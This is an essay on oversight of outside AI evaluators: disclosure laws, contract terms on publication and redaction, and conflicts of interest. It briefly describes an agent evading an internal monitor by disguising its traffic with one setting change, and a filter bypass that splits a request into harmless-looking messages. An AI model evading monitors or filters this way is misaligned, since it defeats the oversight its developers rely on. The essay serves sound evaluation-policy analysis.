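Suppose two developers each hire an evaluator to test a new model's hacking ability. Both evaluators find that the model can carry out some attacks its safeguards should block. The first evaluator considers the remaining risk small and tells the developer to go ahead, while the second recommends a month's delay. Both developers launch on the planned day.

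In California, both developers could write: "An external evaluator tested the model before release and found that it completed some attacks despite our safeguards." Readers could not tell from this sentence which developer had ignored a warning, but it covers the evaluator's involvement and the result, which is probably all that SB 53 requires on the subject. From January, the same sentence should also be enough in New York, and in Illinois if it is published in a machine-readable file.

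From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might well find the second evaluator's recommendation. But the auditor would be checking whether the company complied with section 10, and a company can comply while rejecting advice. Unless the company's safety framework promised to follow or publish such advice, the auditor would have no deviation to report. The audit report might also appear many months after the launch.

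Under the EU Code, each developer would have to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision. Each might truthfully write that it had considered the external evaluation alongside its own tests and judged the risk acceptable. If the AI Office received a report containing the second evaluator's recommendation, officials would see the difference between the two cases and could ask about it. They might miss it if the evaluator gave the advice in a call, or if a contract kept the report confidential. The public would have only the summary, if the developer published one.

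Even if the state designated both evaluators under SB 813, the two launches would still look the same to outsiders.

California and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. These bans are probably the best protection American readers have at present, but they may not close the gap. If the second developer wrote, "Outside experts reviewed the model and we addressed their concerns," the bans could well apply, because the experts' main concern was the launch date. They work much less well against the plainer sentence, which makes no claim about what the evaluator advised. Both states also exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. And the attorney general would first have to learn about the advice, which perhaps only the developer and the evaluator know of.

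A developer could close the gap itself by promising in its safety framework to publish any outside recommendation against a release. Under SB 53, it could then be fined for breaking that promise. A competitor that made no such promise could keep the same advice private at no legal risk, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague on this point.

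## Who controls what evaluators may tell the public?

If a developer leaves an evaluator's warning out of its system card, the contract the evaluator signed before seeing the model mostly determines whether the evaluator may publish the warning itself.

Suppose an evaluator working inside a company runs 100 simulated attacks and finds that the company's monitoring software catches only 70. An engineer then mentions over lunch that managers have known about the weakness since spring. The evaluator wants to publish both facts.

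Under a nondisclosure agreement, the evaluator must keep secret anything it learned from the company that is not already public. That normally covers most of what the evaluator would want to publish, so the contract has to make exceptions. The company will usually want to review the report before publication as well. If the company can only comment, the evaluator can correct any mistakes and publish anyway, but if the company has to approve the text, it has a veto. A right to redact is weaker than a veto, because the company can remove certain information, such as the number of attacks a monitor caught, but has to leave the rest. How much weaker depends on the wording. A right to remove customer data leaves nearly all of the report in place, while a right to remove any non-public information could let the company cut all the evidence for the evaluator's verdict.

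The engineer's remark is harder to deal with, since he may be wrong or may have meant a different system. Some contracts require attestation, meaning the company must formally confirm what its staff said before the evaluator can publish it. Some also let the evaluator say that the company removed something. Without that right, readers can't tell whether a report is complete or is missing its most important part.

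These terms matter more now than when evaluators mainly tested models that were about to go on sale. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR notes that it can freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on access the public now has. After launch, an evaluator can repeat many of its tests as an ordinary customer. But embedded evaluators examine training runs, internal monitoring and models that the company never releases, and nobody can repeat those tests with a customer's access.

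Evaluators also restrict themselves. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff are told not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. They are even warned against confirming that METR has no access to something, because outsiders could work out by elimination what it does have access to. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't infer anything from METR's silence about a model, since METR may have no concerns, may be unable to discuss them, or may never have seen the model.

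### What companies have agreed to

The table compares the main arrangements since late 2025.

| Arrangement | What reaches the public | What the company can keep out | Can readers learn that something is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | A report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams must approve | Anything that depends on non-public information, including conclusions about risk | Only if OpenAI approves the wording |
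| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | An industry-wide report that the companies cannot veto | Any non-public information about themselves; a company can also leave silently | Yes, but METR notes only the removals it considers highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Sensitive information | Not from the evaluators acting alone |
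| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | What Anthropic agrees to | Anything | Only if Anthropic agrees |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers, October 2026 | The evaluator's own report, with no veto | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes, for METR, which can object publicly to excessive cuts |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | METR's report, including its main conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it |
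| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Two reports by Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Yes, and how the gaps affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | An assessment of misbehavior in one large training run | Subjects outside the agreed scope | Partly; OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
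| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Transluce's view of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Results about models used only inside OpenAI | Yes, in general terms, because the exclusion is public |

OpenAI had the power to restrict METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more than it did. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had found that the model posed a low risk, so this case is a weak test of whether the informal understanding would hold if a finding were less favorable.

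For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR removed the veto. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but only as a courtesy. METR made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments.

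The weak point was that any company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved some non-public information for publication. If six companies had joined and two had left because their private reports looked bad, the public would have read about the other four without knowing that any had left. There is no sign that this happened, but under the terms there would be none even if it had. The right to leave also gave the companies bargaining power, since METR would have lost its evidence if they had left.

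METR acknowledges that it accepted this because it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this dependence also affected its judgment on smaller matters. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Any careful author would cut such claims, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been as quick to cut equally weak claims that flattered a company. METR stands by its conclusions but says that future assessments need clearer standards for what the public should learn.

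The later METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI had worse terms in one respect. According to The Straits Times, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, which they had been able to do in some earlier evaluations. There was a good case for keeping most of the 61 pages private, because they described weaknesses in a monitoring system that OpenAI was using. But knowing that OpenAI had removed three paragraphs from the summary would not help anyone plan an attack. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time.

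In October, Anthropic announced three tiers for outside evaluators, which tie the right to publish to the company's trust in the evaluator. According to Clubic, a first-tier evaluator carries out targeted investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and can publish only with Anthropic's consent. A second-tier evaluator gets more access and can publish freely, apart from redactions in categories set beforehand. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation there so far. SecureBio is on the first tier while it reviews the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and may get wider rights afterwards.

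METR's publication terms with Anthropic are the most generous in the table. METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Redactions cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

METR's November assessment of how AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the first major report after the October announcement, doesn't fit the announced tiers very well. METR states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than a short list of categories. One possible explanation is that the parties had agreed on terms for this assessment before Anthropic announced the tiers. Readers who had seen only the October announcement would have expected Anthropic to have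 less control than it did.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR describes this as part of its approach to transparency. Its About page also refers readers to its principles for such engagements, called its "approach to working with AI companies". An evaluator that publishes its conditions in advance has a better chance of getting them, because a developer that refuses one has to explain why the evaluator accepted less than usual.

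### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes some strong protections. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert controls and another on testing, internal use and detection. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. If information is removed, Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

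Both parties have also announced that the reports are coming, which is itself a protection because people would notice if one never appeared. A company can veto a report most easily when nobody outside knows that an evaluation took place.

Most of the criticism is about what the assessors can see. In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack channels, where employees discuss their work. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according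 to Clubic.

Mother Jones points out that under Apollo's terms OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Withholding a document can do more harm than redacting it, because Apollo can tell readers about a redaction but may never learn that a withheld document exists.

In a statement to NPR, OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards for embedded evaluations. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, wrote that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. According to ITPro, the company also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord.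 Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

OpenAI's answer explains why a cautious company might proceed in stages, but it doesn't make the November terms employee-like. Starting small has some merit, and Anthropic also gives newer partners less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown that they can keep secrets. But METR is not a new partner for OpenAI, having tested GPT-4 in 2023, and the lack of standards was already known in September, when Altman made the promise.

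The argument is more bitter because in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three, says that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Altman had already made a public commitment, and Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. All three researchers consider the November programme a retreat from that commitment and argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

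OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers because of what they shared, and they criticize the company for withholding information. Both could be right, since a company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who breaks a confidentiality rule even if the rule is too strict. Either way, the remaining employees have a new reason to be careful around outsiders. Mowshowitz worries about this chilling effect, which could reduce what the assessors learn even from people whom OpenAI has approved.

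### A verdict the public cannot check

If the contract lets the evaluator publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it, the public cannot check the conclusion.

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR estimated that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. To see whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous within six months, METR extrapolated the past trend aggressively and got 13 hours and 25 minutes. It believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, which was still too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering.

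METR's calculation included a 60-day allowance for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similarly capable models internally before release. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. On this point, METR's public table of OpenAI's assurances discloses only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. Readers can test how much a different allowance changes the answer, but they can't see the information that reassured METR.

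METR's conclusion also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it had not independently verified the company's assurances and had assumed they were true. Readers therefore had to trust both that OpenAI had told METR the truth and that METR had reported OpenAI's statements accurately.

The difficulty is much greater in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to remove.

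Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. This ambiguity makes the loss more serious, because another expert who saw the data might have reached a different conclusion or noticed an explanation that both teams had missed. If the data had clearly supported one interpretation, readers would have lost little by relying on METR's interpretation.

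The verdict was unwelcome to Anthropic, and people usually have more reason to believe an evaluator when its conclusion goes against the interests of whoever controlled the evidence. But Anthropic's interests here are not obvious, because a finding that AI is greatly speeding up its research may alarm regulators and also impress investors.

Companies can avoid redactions by leaving evidence out from the start. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the company's redaction decisions, so the public had a check from someone who had read the redacted material. When METR later reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. The section still relied heavily on non-public evidence that Anthropic had summarised, including internal tests and the survey of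 employees. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the underlying material out. A right to comment on redactions is therefore worth less if the company can keep the same information private and publish a summary.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a more regular process. Loss of control means AI systems acting beyond their developers' ability to stop them. The paper identifies questions on which the public needs more evidence and suggests how developers could work with METR to produce and share it. Agreeing on the questions first would make it easier to notice which ones went unanswered.

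### How much secrecy is necessary?

Anthropic argues it cannot make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares this to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though Clubic notes the company admits the parallel is imperfect.

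Bank examiners also keep most of what they find secret, and American regulators do not publish the ratings they give individual banks. This can work because a regulator that finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it. The biggest difference is that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and gets most of its power from publishing, so secrecy weakens it more than it weakens a bank regulator.

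The arguments for confidentiality are still good, but they may justify much less than a veto, perhaps only a narrow right to redact. The company could then remove information only in categories named in advance. It could not alter or remove the conclusions, and the evaluator could always say that something was missing and how much it mattered.

Security is the easiest case. If an evaluator finds a way around a company's safeguards, it shouldn't publish instructions before the company has fixed the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A company could have a narrow right to redact such details until the fix is in place. But the delay needs a limit. If a company had 90 days to respond and launched the model in the second week, the public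 would get the warning long after the launch. The evaluator could avoid this by announcing immediately that it had found a serious flaw and withholding the details.

Trade secrets are a harder case because companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, The Straits Times reports. A veto over publication does little to prevent this, since someone who means to leak a secret won't put it in the draft. Anthropic addresses the risk better by keeping the METR team's work separate even from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects.

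A published report can also accidentally reveal secrets, and a narrow right to remove details of architecture or computing power would usually prevent this. That right wasn't designed for cases like METR's November assessment, where the subject of the report was itself commercially sensitive. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and people who fear a race between AI companies might want the same information kept private. But almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same, so allowing redactions for this reason would defeat the purpose of keeping the right narrow.

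In such cases the parties could publish a less revealing form of the evidence, such as a range for the speed-up without the methods behind it. Or the company could show the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator that had no part in the first assessment, which would say publicly whether it agreed. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single interpretation of ambiguous data.

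The last argument is that employees may speak more freely if they know their words won't appear in a report, and that companies may let evaluators talk to more people. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses this through attestation. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

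Under these terms, Apollo would probably look for records to check the lunchtime remark about the faulty monitor. If it found an email from the spring, it could establish the fact without the engineer, although OpenAI might still ask to redact the email. If it found nothing, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI could reasonably object to answering for every rumour among its staff, and an engineer can easily be mistaken about what managers knew. But OpenAI would also be deciding whether to confirm an embarrassing fact about its own managers.

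A narrower rule would let the company remove anything that identified the engineer and add its own reply to the report. The evaluator could then publish the remark as an unconfirmed statement by an employee, alongside any denial from the company. Some engineers would still keep quiet, especially after the October dismissals. The attestation rule doesn't obviously protect them any better, because Apollo has to ask their employer to confirm the remark.

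## How are evaluators' conflicts of interest managed?

When a company removes the evidence from a report, readers must rely mostly on the evaluator's judgment, so they need to know what might have swayed it. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or organisational stake that could bias that judgment. Having one is not misconduct, as MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* states. The policy covers MIT's own researchers and often lets them keep the interest and do the work, as long as the university can manage the conflict.

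AI evaluators can rarely avoid conflicts of interest altogether, because developers own the models and most of the evidence about them. Developers also employ, or used to employ, many of the people who know how to test the models.

### What could sway an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts to get past a safeguard. Four succeed, 90 fail, and six end ambiguously, for example because the model gave half of a dangerous answer. The developer allows at most five successes. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer could report a pass without lying, by counting the six ambiguous attempts as failures. An evaluator with a grudge could fail the same safeguard by counting two of them as successes.

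Fees give an evaluator the most obvious reason to be lenient, because it may want the developer to hire it again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first did not give the top rating. But an evaluator that sells follow-up work may earn more from a worrying result. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product while it assesses OpenAI's controls. It could gain from a report that made companies nervous about their own monitoring, or from one that pleased a possible customer. Nothing suggests that either incentive has affected its work.

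Free model use is a payment in kind that, unlike most grants, can be withdrawn at any time. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects. They found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to carry on without a provider's approval as part of independence. The study is good evidence that these teams were vulnerable to pressure, but not that any of them softened a finding.

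An evaluator that pays all its own costs still needs the developer to give it access for future evaluations. This dependence may be the hardest conflict of interest to remove, and METR has admitted that its working relationships with developers affected some of its choices in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

A researcher who owns $200,000 of a developer's shares loses money if her report delays a profitable launch, while owning shares in a competitor gives her an incentive to delay it. Nearly everyone with a pension owns a little Alphabet or Microsoft stock, so a sensible rule has to ignore such small, indirect holdings.

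Donors can also have a stake in an evaluator's findings. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. An investor might prefer a mild report on Anthropic. But many donors give to this field because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they might lose interest in an evaluator that never found anything alarming. METR has agreed with Anthropic several times that a risk was low, which is some evidence that it can disappoint those donors.

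Personal ties between evaluators and developers are common because the field is small. An evaluator may be married to a developer's employee, share a house with one, or hope to become one. Past jobs can also bias evaluators, since a former employee may trust old colleagues too much or may have left angry. If one of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October joined an evaluation organization and assessed the company, OpenAI could fairly ask for someone else, even if the work was careful.

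Ideological commitment is harder to manage, because people who have thought seriously about AI risk usually hold strong opinions about it. Someone who wants AI development to stop may read ambiguous results as signs of danger, while someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated may read them as noise. Kalkar and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to measure such conflicts. In the meantime, they want evaluators to state their value judgments openly and keep a record that connects each finding to the evidence and choices behind it. Such a record would let readers of the report on the 100 attempts decide for themselves how to count the six ambiguous ones.

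The last conflict is the self-review threat, the risk of bias when an organisation assesses work it helped to design. An organisation that recommended a safeguard will be reluctant to report that it fails. It may also miss the failure in good faith, since it is likely to overlook the same problems in the test that it overlooked when giving the advice. Self-review can also make an evaluator too harsh, because if the developer ignored some of its advice, a bad result would show that the evaluator had been right.

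### From disclosure to outside payment

The usual remedies, roughly from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, recusal, separate teams, cooling-off periods, divestment, bans, and having someone other than the developer pay or choose the evaluator.

Disclosure tells readers about a conflict without removing it, and whether they use the information well is an empirical question. Disclosure inside an organisation serves a separate purpose, which is to let managers keep researchers off projects where they have a conflict. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has required staff who investigate grants to list any family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and former employers that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. An evaluator could keep similar lists privately and publish only the ties relevant to a report.

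Recusal means that a person with a conflict stays out of the assessment. It works well for individual conflicts, such as owning shares in the developer or having a spouse who works there, but does nothing about a conflict that affects the whole organisation. If METR depends on a developer's goodwill, for example, all of its researchers share that conflict, and recusing them would leave no one to do the assessment.

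An organisation that both advises and assesses a developer can try to manage the conflict by separating the two teams, so that the people who advised the developer do not talk to the people who assess it. This can keep information from spreading, but both teams still share a director and finances.

A cooling-off period requires someone to wait before taking certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues suggest including these periods in contracts for embedded assessments, to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets elsewhere. In financial auditing, they are meant to protect the public. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial reporting job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. Without this rule, an auditor might be lenient with a future employer, or might later find it too easy to get past former colleagues' checks. A contract written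 only to protect secrets might let an evaluator join the developer she had just assessed, because the secrets would stay with that developer.

Divestment, when possible, removes a financial conflict completely. But shares in a private AI company are often hard to sell, so a former employee who joins an evaluator may have to keep hers for years. While she held them, she would have to stay out of any assessment of that company.

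Bans rule out a conflict of interest in advance. They are easy to enforce when it is clear what they prohibit, as with a ban on fees that depend on the result. But people can comply with a ban and still get the same benefit another way, such as by accepting free credits instead of cash.

The strongest remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. This would at least stop an evaluator's income from depending on one developer. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it would need to give up any say in who receives the money.

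Kalkar and colleagues would go further and make the payments compulsory. Companies would pay their fees in advance to a fund administrator, which would choose the evaluator, assign the work and pay for it. Neither companies nor evaluators could help govern the fund. Some of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The idea comes partly from American drug regulation, where companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992.

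A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can appoint an outside expert to review a bank at the bank's expense. A government could copy that arrangement for AI without first setting up a fund. Whether the developer or a fund paid, the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access, and a developer could be slow and unhelpful with an evaluator it disliked. A law would therefore also have to require developers to cooperate.

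### What evaluators' own policies require

METR and Apollo Research have taken nearly opposite positions on fees. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments and relies on donations instead. It cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, but this rule doesn't cover investors in those companies.

Apollo Research generally asks its clients for a fair market price, which it sees as normal for the kind of established industry it wants evaluation to become. It turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It recuses staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, and declines work that would misrepresent its research.

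METR's approach avoids conflicts of interest less fully than it appears to. The free tokens it gets from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cover research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR does not treat these tokens as funding, whereas OpenAI counts credits for its models as a form of compensation when it pays assessors. An evaluator needs to use the model it is testing, so it makes sense not to charge for that use, but tokens for its other work are more like a subsidy.

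How much this matters depends on what the tokens are worth. If they were worth $2 million a year, METR could replace them easily, given the $71 million in commitments it raised over six months. At $40 million a year, they would be hard to replace. METR could let readers judge by publishing an annual estimate of the value of the tokens it receives from each company.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does others without payment. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report, and it also discloses other conflicts relevant to an assessment. It never lets funding depend on results or gives a developer organisational or financial control over its work. SecureBio says these practices are how it implements the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

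Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should also recuse themselves from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose audits in which lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Under either rule, many people with some influence on a report could still own shares, such as a manager outside the evaluation team who decides how much time the team gets and edits the final draft.

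The Securities and Exchange Commission's auditor independence rule, 17 CFR 210.2-01, would cover that manager. It bars direct investments in the client by the accounting firm, the audit team, anyone who supervises the team, and the other partners in the lead partner's office, along with their spouses and dependants. It also bars fees that depend on results and requires the lead partner to leave the audit after five years. Embedded evaluators have no obvious equivalent of this time limit, although working alongside the same engineers for years could make them less suspicious.

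The SEC's general test is that an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't judge impartially. The SEC considers, among other things, whether the relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, or has the auditor check its own work, act as the client's management or argue the client's case. This test is stricter than asking whether the auditor was in fact biased, which would be hard to prove.

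A general test is useful because companies keep creating arrangements that specific rules don't anticipate. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to spin out a full-service evaluation practice. A rule about staff shareholdings wouldn't cover that partnership. Someone applying the SEC's test would ask whether Anthropic and the new practice would profit together, and whether a reasonable outsider would trust the practice's report on Claude.

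### Advice in March, an assessment in September

In March, a developer pays an evaluation organisation for advice on a filter that will block requests for help with hacking. Two of the organisation's researchers recommend that the filter check each message separately, because checking whole conversations would be slow and expensive. They also suggest how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. The developer follows both suggestions. In September, it asks the same organisation to test whether the filter is good enough for a release. Nobody at the organisation owns shares in the developer, and the fee will not depend on the result.

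An attacker might get past this filter by splitting a dangerous request into six harmless-looking messages. A good test would try that early. But the two researchers decided in March that checking single messages was enough, so they may not think to try it. If they did and the attack worked, they would have to criticise their own advice.

No policy in the table was written for this exact case, so several of the answers are interpretations.

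| Policy or proposal | Could the organisation take the September job? | What would it have to do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's stated commitment | Probably | Reduce the conflict where possible, perhaps by sending other researchers, and disclose in the report whatever remains |
| Apollo Research's four published rules | Yes | Nothing specific, since they do not mention earlier advice, but it could not misrepresent the research |
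| SecureBio's practices under AEF-1 | Yes | Disclose the March work in the public report |
| The equity rules in AEF-1 and Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Nothing, because nobody owns shares |
| The evaluators' open letter on embedded assessments | Unclear | Have no other significant commercial business with the developer; the letter may not reach a small job that has ended |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | No | Choose between selling advice to the developer and evaluating it |
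| The SEC's rule, by analogy | No | Leave the assessment to another firm, even if it has a separate team available |

The evaluators' policies differ greatly from the SEC's rule. Most of the published AI rules are about money, and the money in this case is unremarkable. If the organisation had given its advice in March for free, it would have even less to disclose under a policy that dealt only with funding, but its researchers would be just as reluctant to find fault with that advice. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal has the same weakness, because it would stop evaluators from selling advice but not from giving it away.

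A longer cooling-off period would not help much either. Cooling-off periods work when an attachment fades, as it might with a former employer. But the filter's design will still be the organisation's own work after two years, so the conflict lasts until the developer replaces the design. Financial auditors face less of this problem because each year's accounts are new.

The case would look different if the organisation had spent March attacking an existing filter and reporting the weaknesses. METR did similar work at Anthropic this year, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, which let the agent avoid the monitor entirely. If Anthropic fixed that and asked METR to check, METR would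 be testing a repair that Anthropic had made, and would be well placed to do so because it knows exactly how the original attack worked.

Broad recommendations, such as METR's that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its own use of Claude Code, fall somewhere in between. METR reviewed parts of a later Anthropic risk report. If a developer adopts such a recommendation and the evaluator later praises it, readers should know where the idea came from, but the evaluator hasn't designed anything. Financial auditors also return each year to check controls they recommended. The March advice on the filter goes further, because it determined what the filter would look at and when it would block a message.

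The developer in the example should therefore hire someone else in September. If no other qualified evaluator is free before the launch, the organisation should send researchers who had no part in the March work, publish the March recommendations with the results, and ask another group to try the split-message attack. The report should also say that this arrangement was second best.

### Who would be left?

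Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude most of the people who know how to do the work, because much of the field's expertise comes from the companies it evaluates. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and that the labs' rapidly rising pay makes this harder. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's alignment techniques will work on future models takes expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Most people with that experience got it at a developer, where they probably also received shares and made friends. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started the team that tested GPT-4.

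Suppose 40 people in the world could properly test a new kind of safeguard. Twelve are current or former employees of the developer and hold its shares. Nine others have a partner or close friend there, seven have advised it, and six work for its competitors. Excluding all of them would leave six people, and four of those might be busy. The developer would then have to wait a long time or use evaluators who did not understand the safeguard. Missing a flaw through inexperience does as much harm as overlooking it out of loyalty, and readers of the evaluators' report would have no sign that it had happened.

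This is a good objection to applying one strict rule to everybody, but an evaluator can also match its restrictions to each person's role. MIT requires its researchers to eliminate some conflicts and manages many others. An evaluator could do something similar and be strictest with whoever decides the conclusion. A former employee with shares might explain to the team how the developer's systems work, without scoring any tests or seeing the draft. Someone with a close friend at the company could run attacks that a computer scores automatically, but not decide what to do with the six ambiguous results. In the imaginary field of 40, this might let 20 people return in limited roles, and the six people without conflicts would have to lead.

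Even the SEC's rule works partly like this. An accountant in a distant office who has nothing to do with an audit can generally own the client's shares, and a former employee of the client can join the firm if she stays out of audits that cover her time there. But the rule does not relax the standard for the firm itself when good auditors are scarce.

AI evaluators could copy that too. The shortage is of people, and the worst organisational conflicts can be banned without losing any of them. A ban on fees that depend on results excludes nobody, since an evaluator can sign a different contract. Banning developers from owning shares in their evaluators excludes nobody either. A ban on self-review would be more disruptive, because an organisation would have to choose between advising and assessing, and some specialties may have only two or three organisations. Kalkar and colleagues, like Brundage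 and colleagues, would allow consortia, which would soften this loss. The organisation that advised on the filter could then explain the filter's design to the other members and leave the testing to them.

A serious weakness of proportionate rules is that somebody has to decide what is proportionate. At MIT, the university decides, and the researcher has to accept its decision. An evaluator that decides for itself has a strong incentive to conclude that disclosure is enough, especially if recusing its best researcher would mean losing the contract. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an outside body periodically review evaluators' conflict controls, but no such body exists yet. Until one does, an evaluator could ask a board member with no part in the engagement to decide, and publish the reasons whenever the work goes ahead despite a conflict.

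## Does disclosing an adviser's role or conflict improve decisions?

Virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*, and the AI evaluators' policies do too. In experiments, people who know about an adviser's conflict often fail to allow for it and make better decisions, and some end up worse off than people who didn't know. Disclosure works better when it leads advisers to avoid the conflict. The strongest results, though, come from a study in India that changed who chose, paid and checked a group of auditors.

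This evidence is indirect because none of these experiments involved AI. Adan and colleagues studied AI evaluators directly but did not test whether conflicts of interest changed any findings.

### Warnings that backfire

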